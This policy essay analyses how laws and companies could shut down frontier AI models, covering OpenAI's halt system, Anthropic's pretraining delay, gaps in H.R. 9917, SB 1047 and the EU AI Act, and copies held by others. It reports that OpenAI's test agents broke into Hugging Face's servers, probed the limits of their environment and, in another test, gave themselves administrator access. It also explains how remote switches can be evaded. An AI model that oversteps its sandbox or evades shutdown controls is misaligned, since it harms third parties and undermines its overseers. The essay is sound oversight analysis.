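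The system stops a research job by withholding permission to run the model. A job, such as a training run or a test of an agent, has to send repeated requests to OpenAI's servers to run the model. When a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, its identification number goes to the central system. The next time the job requests output, the servers check its permission and reject the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are stored temporarily, a delay OpenAI wants to eliminate. These details appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report.

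If the central system fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request that depends on it, which should stop the models. This is a sensible change after what happened in September, when a failed switch left the model running, but a fault could now interrupt a lot of harmless research.

OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects "every research inference workload", including agents that produce material for training and evaluation. The Chinese report makes the slightly more cautious claim that the protection covers all research jobs with frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to others. Customers' requests go through separate, more centralised infrastructure with its own procedures for taking a model offline. OpenAI also treats everyday use by its staff as a separate stage from research, so an order to stop a research job would not necessarily stop an employee's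 coding agent.

Stopping a job's output does not delete the model's weights or any earlier versions saved during training. Other jobs can keep using the same model unless someone stops them too, and a program that an agent has already started may keep running.

Refusing requests for output soon stalls reinforcement learning, but it would not stop pretraining, which mostly teaches a model to predict existing text. OpenAI can presumably cancel a pretraining run in other ways, but the 35-second figure does not measure how long that takes.

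The figure also covers only the time after someone decides to act. Such a system could have saved most of the two and a half hours in September, but it would have made little difference at first in July, because OpenAI took four days to discover that the agents were its own.

### Anthropic's delay and release hold

In August, Anthropic, which had published a 186-page risk report, said it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But by the end of November, the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026).

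Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026)). The 2023 policy would have required a pause in a situation much like this one, but Anthropic had since dropped that promise, so the delay was voluntary. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

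The delay applies to pretraining, while other research and development continues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Customers can still use the current Claude models. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety-related projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). This move probably slows some of the work that the delay doesn't cover.

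Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) until its filters against misuse improve. A pause on general release still lets a company give a model to selected partners while withholding it from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Like California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, this wait restricts only one use of a model.

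How much the delay achieves is unclear. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks may set Anthropic back considerably in its race with OpenAI while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model, because Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if better security makes the eventual model harder to steal, which was one of Amodei's main reasons for waiting.

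### The eight items under voluntary measures

Suppose the developer in the eight-item example adopted each of these measures in turn, and that its current model was among its most capable.

| Item | OpenAI's halt system | OpenAI's September pause | Anthropic's November measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer service | No, it has separate controls | Apparently not | No |
| 2. Copy hosted by a cloud company | No | Apparently not | No |
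| 3. Internal agents | Yes in research jobs; unclear in everyday work | Yes, if they use tools | Only a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build others |
| 4. Successor in training | Reinforcement learning, but not pretraining | Yes | Only if pretraining has not begun |
| 5. Developer's own fine-tuned version | Only in research jobs | Further training and use with tools | Perhaps its general release, if it counts as a new model |
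| 6. Customer's fine-tuned version | No | Apparently not | No |
| 7. Older model with published weights | No | No | No |
| 8. Stolen copy | No | No | No |

OpenAI's measures are strongest on items 3 and 4, where an export order like the Commerce Department's June letter is weakest. This is mostly because the department was concerned with what foreign users might do with a model, while OpenAI was worried about what its models might do during training and testing. A legislature that copied only one approach would leave out much of what the other covers.

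Anthropic's delay applies to a training run that has not started, so a rule modelled on it would let the run continue if the successor were already in pretraining. Waiting before a run is cheaper than interrupting one, and the company can use the time to improve its security. But a developer may discover a dangerous ability only during training, when it is too late for this kind of delay. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, suggests a partial answer. It argues that a developer should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before *continuing* it, which would put the burden on the company to justify carrying on. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence.

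Outsiders can check one of Anthropic's two main measures much more easily than the other. They would notice if a new model went on general sale, but they couldn't tell from chip activity whether a pretraining run had started, because the company's chips will be busy in December either way. One reason to believe Amodei about the delay is that Anthropic has been a listed company since November 19, so shareholders could sue over a false statement.

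People with access inside a company could establish whether it had stopped a training run. Anthropic gave outsiders this kind of access earlier in the autumn, when it let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In his essay, Amodei proposes making this kind of scrutiny permanent, with independent evaluators given "employee-like access" to AI companies.

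## How can a developer comply while the dangerous system keeps running?

An evaluator with that kind of access could establish whether a company had carried out a shutdown. But if the law defined the shutdown too narrowly, the evaluator might truthfully report full compliance while the dangerous system was still running.

### Five gaps in the wording

A rule that stops only customers' access lets the staff's agents (item 3 in the eight-item example) keep running. The cause is often a narrow definition of "deploy". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy advanced AI unless they cooperate with federal evaluations. But it counts a system as deployed only when someone has access to it "outside the custody of the developer". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that the ban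 gives the government no way to act against a system that never leaves the company.

The internal version may also be more dangerous. Kwon and Casper note that researchers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to edit the company's code or launch training runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much customer safeguards matter. When the company repeated the kind of test that led to the July attack, it found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A rule that covers only customer access could therefore shut down the safer copies and leave the riskier ones running.

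H.R. 9917's phrase "stop inference" leaves out at least part of the successor's training (item 4), which matters if the danger comes from training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack and found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment as the run went on. Training sometimes rewarded them for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The run used reinforcement learning. A court might treat that as a kind of inference, but a developer could reasonably argue that it isn't. If the developer won, it could switch off its current model as ordered and keep training a more capable one with the same tendency to probe its limits.

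Some rules don't cover unreleased models. If a law covers only models that a company makes "available to a third party", the developer needs no means of stopping the successor until release, even if the staff's agents already run on it every day. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Some models are never released, and a developer that found the shutdown duty expensive would have one more reason to keep its best model internal.

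It is also hard to replace release with another starting point. Kwon and Casper argue that a model can pass gradually from experiments into routine work, with no clear moment of deployment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word.

An order that names one model may miss a version the developer has fine-tuned itself (item 5) or a successor with a new name. The Commerce Department's June order could name Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic had already announced them under those names. Internal models are harder to name because, as Kwon and Casper explain, one model can split into several variants that each keep changing. The developer decides what to call them, and officials may not know they exist. A developer could therefore obey the order as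 written, without any dishonesty, and keep an unnamed version running.

The last gap is that a law can require a shutdown capability without requiring anyone to test or time it. This could affect even the customer service (item 1), because an untested switch may not work. H.R. 9917 requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" but not to test it, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September when the company needed it. SB 1047 was better because it would have required an independent audit every year from 2026 and an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, according to the copy of its final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The auditor would have had to assess the shutdown capability along with the developer's other duties, but not to watch anyone use it.

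The missing time limit could matter as much as the missing test. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is more than 160 an hour on average, and most of the work happened on a single day. A developer might be able to call a six-hour shutdown "prompt", but at that average rate such agents could take nearly a thousand more actions before it was complete.

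Even a fast, well-tested switch is useless if nobody decides to use it. Perez used language models to code incident reports and counted 972 cases of harm in which no stop was used. A stop was already available in 340 of them.

### The agents in OpenAI's test

The Hugging Face attack is a good test of these definitions because the systems that caused the harm were not serving customers. At least two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, part of a generation that OpenAI had held back at the government's request and released by July 9. The other, a research prototype of similar size that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was responsible for most of the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) stated soon afterwards that it had never intended to release the prototype. Both models were in an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities.

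The test ran on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but the agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They reached an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and accounts on several other services.

Hugging Face's records of the attack run from July 9 to July 13. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside its infrastructure, according to the company's figure, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They then turned back to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, ten days after the first recorded action, and linked the agents to the attack the next day.

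OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, while the company was training several research models, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, Axios reports. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected software and restarted its tests.

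OpenAI reported no effect on its products or their availability, so an inspector who checked only the customer-facing service would have seen nothing wrong.

An order that named the models would not have worked well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, stated that the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's first statement, five days later, named GPT-5.6 Sol but described the prototype only as a more capable "pre-release model". By then a third model, from the same family as Astra, had given itself administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems in a separate test. An order that named only GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed the prototype, which was mainly responsible for the attack, and one that also listed the prototype would still have missed the third model.

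### Would the main texts have covered them?

The table compares SB 1047 and H.R. 9917 with the EU AI Act and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It assumes that both bills were in force in July and that the models were expensive enough to qualify.

| Text | Did OpenAI have to be able to stop the agents? | Could anyone have ordered it to? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Yes | A court, if OpenAI had violated the act |
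| H.R. 9917 | Yes on a broad reading, no on a narrow one | The Secretary of Homeland Security, unless the exclusion for testing applied |
| EU AI Act | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Only OpenAI's own leaders and board |

SB 1047 does best because OpenAI "controlled" both models in any ordinary sense, and its duty to be able to shut them down would have begun before it trained them. A developer would not have had to assess a model's dangers before using it only for training or "reasonable evaluation", but would still have needed to be able to shut it down. The bill's drafters evidently saw that a developer may need both to test a dangerous model and to be able to stop the test.

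That would not necessarily have changed what happened. On June 27 OpenAI's staff apparently could have stopped the evaluation and chose not to. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to follow its own safety protocol, so it would have made a difference only if that protocol had listed something like the June alert as a reason for a shutdown. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but only for a violation of the act, and would first have had to find out whose agents were involved.

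For H.R. 9917, the answer depends on whether a covered company must be able to stop all its expensive systems or only the ones it sells. The narrow reading excludes the prototype and perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released in July 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. The broad reading includes both. The bill's exclusion for testing does not affect this standing duty, because it appears in the definitions of a covered incident and a loss of control, not of a covered system.

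The exclusion does matter for an emergency order. OpenAI could have relied on it for the July attack, but not easily for the agents that reached the internet in May, because they were being trained rather than tested. If the half-trained model had already cost $100 million, the bill might have covered the early warning in May more clearly than the attack in July.

The U.S. Congress bill also gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. A report on the late-May activity would have been due around mid-June, several weeks before the attack. But OpenAI would probably have argued that only one team had seen the activity and nobody had understood what it meant. The reporting duty would have been most useful if the law had treated the team's knowledge as the company's.

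The EU AI Act is the hardest case because lawyers disagree about whether it covers internal use at all. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out an argument that it does. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A model can do very little on its own, so a company has to build it into a system before its staff can use it. The Act's introductory text treats a model as on the market once its provider has put such a system into service. Kwon and Casper think most internal models in regular use would fall under the Act by this route.

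There are two difficulties with this. First, the same passage, reproduced in the EU AI Act's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, exempts a company from the model rules when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving outsiders and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence limits this exemption by adding that the most capable models, those with systemic risk, should "always" be subject to the rules. Second, and more seriously for the July case, the Act does not apply to testing before a company puts a model into service. Even on Pistillo's reading, the prototype was probably outside the Act, unless OpenAI's staff in Europe were also using it for ordinary work.

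GPT-5.6 Sol is different because it was already on sale. But the Commission's remedy would have been to restrict its supply in Europe, which would have left the test running. The Commission also could not have done this in July, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2. Article 14's stop button would not have helped either, because it is for high-risk systems and, as Perez points out, no public authority can press it.

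In its framework, OpenAI promised to halt development only for a Critical model, and it had none until Astra. High models needed safeguards only before release, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. The framework therefore did not require OpenAI to stop, but the company stopped the runs anyway, then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access.

None of these powers could have achieved much between July 9 and July 19, because officials would not have known which company to contact. An order on July 20 would have reached OpenAI a day after the company began stopping the runs itself. Covering internal tests would therefore help mostly through better preparation and earlier reporting. An emergency order would be more useful if a company had found its runaway agents and refused to stop them.

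### The case for narrow definitions

One legitimate reason for drafters to keep a shutdown duty narrow is that officials can check the shutdown of a public service much more easily than a shutdown inside a company. Kwon and Casper describe a related trade-off between rules based on what a system does, which can be well aimed but rely on the developer's own account, and rules based on a fixed number, which are easier to verify but may cover the wrong systems.

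This is a good argument for precise definitions, but not for limiting a shutdown to the service that customers use. Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model, which would be about as easy to check for staff use as for customer use. Governments also inspect private activity in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. H.R. 9917 already provides for on-site inspection after an order. Inspectors who can check the servers that answer customers can also check the company's internal servers, although the company would reasonably want protection for its trade secrets.

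Another defence is that a model can affect the public only once it is released. Perez's incident data partly support this. Agents acting with limited supervision account for only about 10 percent of the cases, while most involve harms like deepfakes, defamation and misinformation, which typically come from products already in use. A rule about customer access would be relevant to many of these. But Perez also warns that public harms are more likely to be reported than less visible failures, so the data probably undercount what happens inside companies. And the July attack reached the public even though the prototype had not been released. Hugging Face was not using the prototype, so it could not have avoided the risk by choosing a different supplier.

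A narrow law also spares ordinary businesses. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith calls H.R. 9917's $500 million revenue threshold "very, very high" and says it should reassure "the everyday deployer". This is persuasive, but it concerns which companies the law covers. A legislature could keep that threshold and still require the few companies above it to be able to stop everything they run themselves, and a hospital that uses a chatbot would be no worse off.

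The strongest reason for caution is the effect on research. Kwon and Casper warn that a line drawn in the wrong place could discourage useful experiments. Safety tests often need a model without its usual restrictions, to find out the worst it can do. If every successful attack in a test could lead to a government order, companies might test less, which would make the public less safe. Controls can slow research even without a legal duty. OpenAI says its new controls have caused significant delays to frontier research.

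But requiring a developer to be able to stop a test is much less burdensome than requiring it to stop the test, and a careful laboratory would want that ability anyway. An exclusion for tests is also easier to defend while the test stays contained. Pistillo draws a useful comparison with EU chemicals law, which regulates scientific research more lightly if it takes place "under controlled conditions" and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. On the same principle, an AI test could lose its exemption once the agents were operating on someone else's servers. H.R. 9917's exclusion for "other structured testing" has no such limit.

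Finally, a modest law may be easier to pass and can be expanded later. Congressman Moran defended his bill with Lieu as "achievable policy", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). His political point is fair, since SB 1047 would have required more and never took effect. The bill's yearly updates could also extend it to unreleased models without another vote in Congress.

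How much a later rule could fix depends on which definitions it may change. The cybersecurity agency can update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, but not that of a covered incident, although Roll Call reported that the agency would also decide which incidents the bill covers. If a court decided that the exclusion for testing applied to agents that had escaped from a test, only Congress could change the definition. The agency could perhaps cover training without changing a definition, because the measures it must consider include altering the "compute allocation" for a system, and a training run uses a great deal of computing power.

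## Can a shutdown duty reach fine-tuned versions and copies that others hold?

A law could close every gap in a narrow definition by requiring developers to stop all versions and copies of their models, but developers would be unable to stop some of those copies. Whether a developer can stop a copy depends mainly on who holds the weights. It can switch off even a heavily altered version on its own servers, but not an exact copy on a stranger's laptop.

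### Versions on the developer's own servers

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the new version on its own computers, and the customer uses that version without receiving its weights. The developer can stop it about as easily as its ordinary service, as long as it keeps a record of which versions came from which model. A fine-tune stored as a small add-on stops working when the developer takes down the original weights, but one with its own full set of weights keeps running until someone switches it off separately.

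The law can reasonably treat a model that a customer fine-tunes through the developer's interface as the developer's. In its July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified such a model. The developer might therefore count as the modifier even though the customer chose the training examples.

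The guidelines also treat anything a provider does to its model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's life "rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission defined models this broadly because developers compress models, merge them and train one on another, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. If a shutdown order used the same definition, a developer couldn't keep its own fine-tuned version running just because the order named only the original.

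### Copies that a cloud company hosts

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models from many developers through its Bedrock service. It runs each developer's models in a separate account, and the developers "can't access the model deployment accounts", according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic tells its Bedrock customers in its terms that AWS hosts and manages the service and that Anthropic isn't responsible for it. AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to any model (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). AWS therefore controls whether a model stays available on Bedrock, and a developer that wants its model taken down has to ask AWS to do it.

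When Anthropic asked in June 2026, the process took a few hours. AWS posted a notice of the request at 9:26 p.m. Washington time, about four hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived, according to the status tracker Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). That was fairly quick for a shutdown that needed two companies, but Amazon had little reason to resist, since its own researchers had reportedly found the flaw. A host that doubted the danger and was losing money from the shutdown might take longer.

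AWS also hosts several Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops and publishes for anyone to download. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* refers customers to the licences published with the weights. AWS doesn't need Alibaba's continuing cooperation to run its copies, so Alibaba presumably has no more power over them than over any others. A shutdown duty that covered only developers would miss these copies, even though AWS could turn them off as easily as it turned off Fable 5.

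### Customers' private copies

When a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS makes "a private copy specifically for your use". The customer can encrypt this copy with its own key and later withdraw Bedrock's permission to use that key (AWS's *Encryption of custom models*), which should leave the model unusable. The customer and AWS can therefore each stop the copy, but the original developer cannot do so directly.

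Developers have even less control over models on a customer's isolated network. Anthropic described one such case in its legal dispute with the Pentagon over being labelled a supply chain risk. In a March court filing quoted by AI News (2026), an Anthropic executive wrote that the company had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff could not log in to disable a model during an operation. Even an update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider. In April, the company told a federal appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks (Newsday, 2026).

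Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because it was trying to show that it could not sabotage the military. But the claim is plausible, since a classified network that a supplier's staff could enter at will would not be very secure. A law requiring Anthropic to be able to stop every copy of Claude would require it to have the power that the Pentagon was worried about, so Anthropic would have to either persuade the Pentagon to accept a remote switch or stop supplying it with Claude. The law could instead give the duty to the customer, since the Pentagon can presumably turn off its own copy.

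### Published weights and their descendants

Qwen, the most downloaded family of open-weight models, shows how far published weights can spread. Alibaba claimed in August 2026 that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times and made more than 300,000 derivatives from them. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads from its site that year and 151,448 derivatives (TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*). Google's models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million, according to Fortune (2026).

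These figures measure activity only on Hugging Face and leave out private copies and models obtained elsewhere, including from ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform. They also don't show how many copies are in use, because one user can download the same model many times and never run it. Even if only one download in a thousand led to a working copy, there would be about two million copies from Hugging Face in 2026 alone.

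According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research (2026), people were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives to the site every day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, they would have added between 3,240 and 3,780 during the 18 days that Fable 5 was restricted. Some Qwen derivatives are built on other derivatives. For example, Unsloth, a community account, publishes compressed versions and versions prepared for fine-tuning, which other people then build on.

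A recall would need a list of everyone who holds a copy, and no such list exists. Hugging Face could stop new downloads from its site by removing a model, but it couldn't delete the files people already have. Those files work without an internet connection or any contact with Alibaba, and their owners can rename them, merge them with other models or pass them on. A European recall would therefore depend on the voluntary cooperation of people the developer mostly can't identify.

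### Models trained on another model's answers, and stolen copies

A distilled model is less closely related to the original than a fine-tuned version is, because it is trained on the original's answers and contains none of its weights. Shutting down the original does not affect the distilled model. The original's developer may not know that the distilled model exists, because the prompts used to collect those answers can look like ordinary customer requests.

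Most definitions of a derivative would leave out a model that another company distilled from the covered model. The final text of SB 1047 defined every derivative as a "copy" of the covered model, and a distilled model isn't a copy. The bill's first version excluded only models that were "entirely independently trained", so it might have covered distilled models. But that wording could also have covered any model trained on web pages containing another model's answers, which by now probably includes most new models. It seems better to regulate a distilled model according to what it can do, and to make the company that trained it responsible for stopping it.

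A stolen copy is identical to the original, but the developer has no contract with the thief and no account to close. The developer can try to prevent the theft, report it quickly and make the model easier to recognise. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could attribute a model's actions to it "accurately and reliably", according to the copy of the text in AGORA. This duty would have applied only as far as was reasonably possible, and only before the developer released the model or used it for more than training and testing. It wouldn't have stopped a stolen copy, but it might have helped investigators identify the model.

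### When a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility

The EU AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the company becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

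The Commission chose a share because a fixed amount would treat large and small models differently. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. When someone fine-tunes a model the same way its developer trained it, the size cancels out and only the amount of data matters. If the original learned from 15 trillion tokens, a customer would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to become its provider. A fine-tune of 200,000 tokens would be 25 million times too small.

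If a customer cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original model used, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

Suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, so a third is 4 × 10^25. The table shows who would be responsible for a customer's version under the European test and under SB 1047 as its drafters intended it to work. Suppose also that the two largest fine-tunes in the table cost more than $10 million each.

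| Operations used in fine-tuning | Share of the original | EU, if the customer knows the original figure | EU, if the customer cannot know or estimate it | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.008% | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer |
| 5 × 10^24 | 4% | Original developer | Customer | Original developer |
| 3.5 × 10^25 | 29% | Original developer | Customer | Customer |
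| 5 × 10^25 | 42% | Customer | Customer | Customer |

In the second and third rows, two customers could make the same change to the same model, yet only the one that didn't know the original training figure would become a provider, because its threshold is 12 times lower. A developer that keeps its training figures secret could therefore shift responsibility to its customers sooner.

Few customers will come near either threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the one-third threshold. It also notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 93 leaves open who would receive a request to recall a typical customer's fine-tuned version. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so it would probably send the request to the original developer.

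The original developer may be the wrong company to ask for a shutdown, since it can't stop a version that a customer runs on its own machines. The Commission chose the one-third test because a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. That makes sense for deciding who should have assessed the risks beforehand. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power, and the developer of an open-weight model should expect people to try. But foreseeing a modification doesn't give the developer control over the modified copy. A shutdown rule that used the one-third test would make developers responsible for nearly all of the copies that only their customers can stop.

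### Orders to delete models

American law has some precedent for ordering a model destroyed because of its origins. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models they built with unlawfully obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

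The best documented case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misused customers' photos to train facial recognition software. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete all "Affected Work Product", which the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defined as any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information the company had collected from the app's users. Everalbum had 90 days to do so and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

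This definition has no minimum share, so a model would count even if only one photo in a million came from the app. The European test, by contrast, counts a modification only if it uses at least a third of the original computing power. The FTC could be this strict because the duty fell on the company that had done the training and knew, or should have known, what data it had used. The order also bound the company's staff, agents and anyone working in concert with it who had been told about the order. It probably did not bind an independent customer that had already bought a copy of the software.

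The order's effect on a second model built from the first is less clear. A fine-tuned version would still be partly the product of the photos, so "in part" should cover it. A model trained only on the first model's answers is a harder case, because nobody used the photos to train it directly. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) also asked whether the order destroyed the company's intellectual property rights or only one use of them. If the rights survived, the company could perhaps have rebuilt similar software with lawful data.

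The public evidence of compliance contains little about tracing. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, filed a compliance report a year after the order. The FTC agreed to publish it after a campaign group asked (World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*). Paravision wrote one sentence about how it had carried out the deletion duty, stating that it had sent the FTC its written confirmations on time. It did not explain how it had identified the affected models or whether it had looked for others based on them. It also stated that the technology it sold had not been trained on data from the app.

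The law firm Mintz (2024) takes the report as proof that FTC orders have led companies to destroy algorithms. That may well be right, since lying in a sworn statement is a crime and the FTC could demand records and interview staff. But outsiders can't tell from the report which models Paravision deleted, or how many. The FTC later imposed a similar duty on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data from its Kurbo app. Nobody had identified any affected models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022), so a company in that position could comply without deleting any.

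When nobody acts for years, it can become hard to tell whether a deletion reached every derived model. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company in March 2026. In April, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos and told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai said it had not shared the data, but nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from its models survive elsewhere, according to TNW's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

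These orders suggest that a legal duty can cover derived models, even under a very broad definition, as long as the models stay with a company that keeps good training records. The orders offer little help with Qwen's 151,448 derivatives, which belong to many people who never had such records.

### What an impossible duty does

If a legislature ignored these limits and required developers to be able to stop every copy, a judge might well narrow the requirement. No such law has taken effect, so no court has had to interpret one. But lawyers have long held that the law does not compel people to do the impossible, and a court could read "all copies" as all copies that the developer can reasonably stop. That reading would resemble SB 1047's final definition, but developers would not know whether it applied until a court ruled.

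If a developer can't stop downloaded copies of a model because it chose to publish the weights, a court might be less willing to excuse it. Courts tend to have little sympathy for people who make their own duties impossible to perform. A developer whose weights were stolen didn't choose to lose them, so a court could excuse it while holding the publisher liable under the same wording.

Officials might instead leave the rule unenforced, but if every large developer is in breach, officials can pick which one to punish. Anthropic already accuses the Pentagon of using the supply chain designation to retaliate against it over a contract dispute, and a shutdown rule that nobody could meet would give a hostile official another way to retaliate.

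A cautious developer would not want to rely on a judge or a friendly official, so it would probably stop publishing weights. A standard that no developer can meet can also stop the release of closed models. After the government restricted Fable 5 over one reported flaw, Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Anthropic). If no developer can rule out such flaws, requiring developers to do so effectively bans releases.

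There is a serious case for banning publication of the most powerful models' weights. If a legislature believes a model is dangerous enough to need an off switch, it is odd to exempt developers who give up that switch by publishing the weights. Developers also can't recall published weights if they later discover a danger, and some people who keep copies will know how to remove the model's safeguards.

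The strongest practical argument against a ban is that it might not stop people from getting such models. Qwen comes from China, so an American law would do nothing about the copies already in circulation or, without import controls, about Alibaba's next release. American users might also switch to other Chinese models. This argument could weaken if Beijing limits foreign access to the country's best models, which TNW reports it has considered.

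Open weights also protect people from shutdowns that are mistaken or too broad. When the government restricted Fable 5, companies that depended on the model lost it within hours, even if all their staff were American. A company running a downloaded model would have kept working. For a hospital or a foreign government, this independence may be the main reason to choose an open model.

The case for a ban seems convincing for a model that tests have shown to be capable of something like a major cyberattack, and much weaker for a model that merely cost a lot to train. SB 1047 made roughly this distinction in its separate rule on release, which depended on whether the risk was unreasonable. A shutdown duty that developers can't meet doesn't distinguish between the two, because developers would be equally unable to stop copies of a dangerous model and a harmless one.

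### A remote switch in every copy

A developer could try to make compliance possible by building a remote switch into every copy. The software that runs the model could request authorization from the developer's server every few minutes and stop if the request was denied. Alternatively, the developer could encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved users, much as a Bedrock customer can withhold the key to its private copy.

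Both methods depend on something other than the weights, which are only numbers, so anyone with readable weights can load them into other software that never contacts the developer. Encryption protects the weights only until the software decrypts them to run the model. At that point, someone with full control of the machine may be able to copy them. A remote switch could therefore stop copies run by customers who leave the developer's software unchanged, but not copies made from openly published weights or run by a capable thief.

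The developer must also decide what happens if a copy can't reach the server. If it keeps running, anyone can defeat the switch by disconnecting the machine from the internet. If it stops, a network fault could shut down the software in a hospital or power station. OpenAI chose the second option in the system it built for its research jobs, but a pause in research does much less harm than a pause in a power station's controls.

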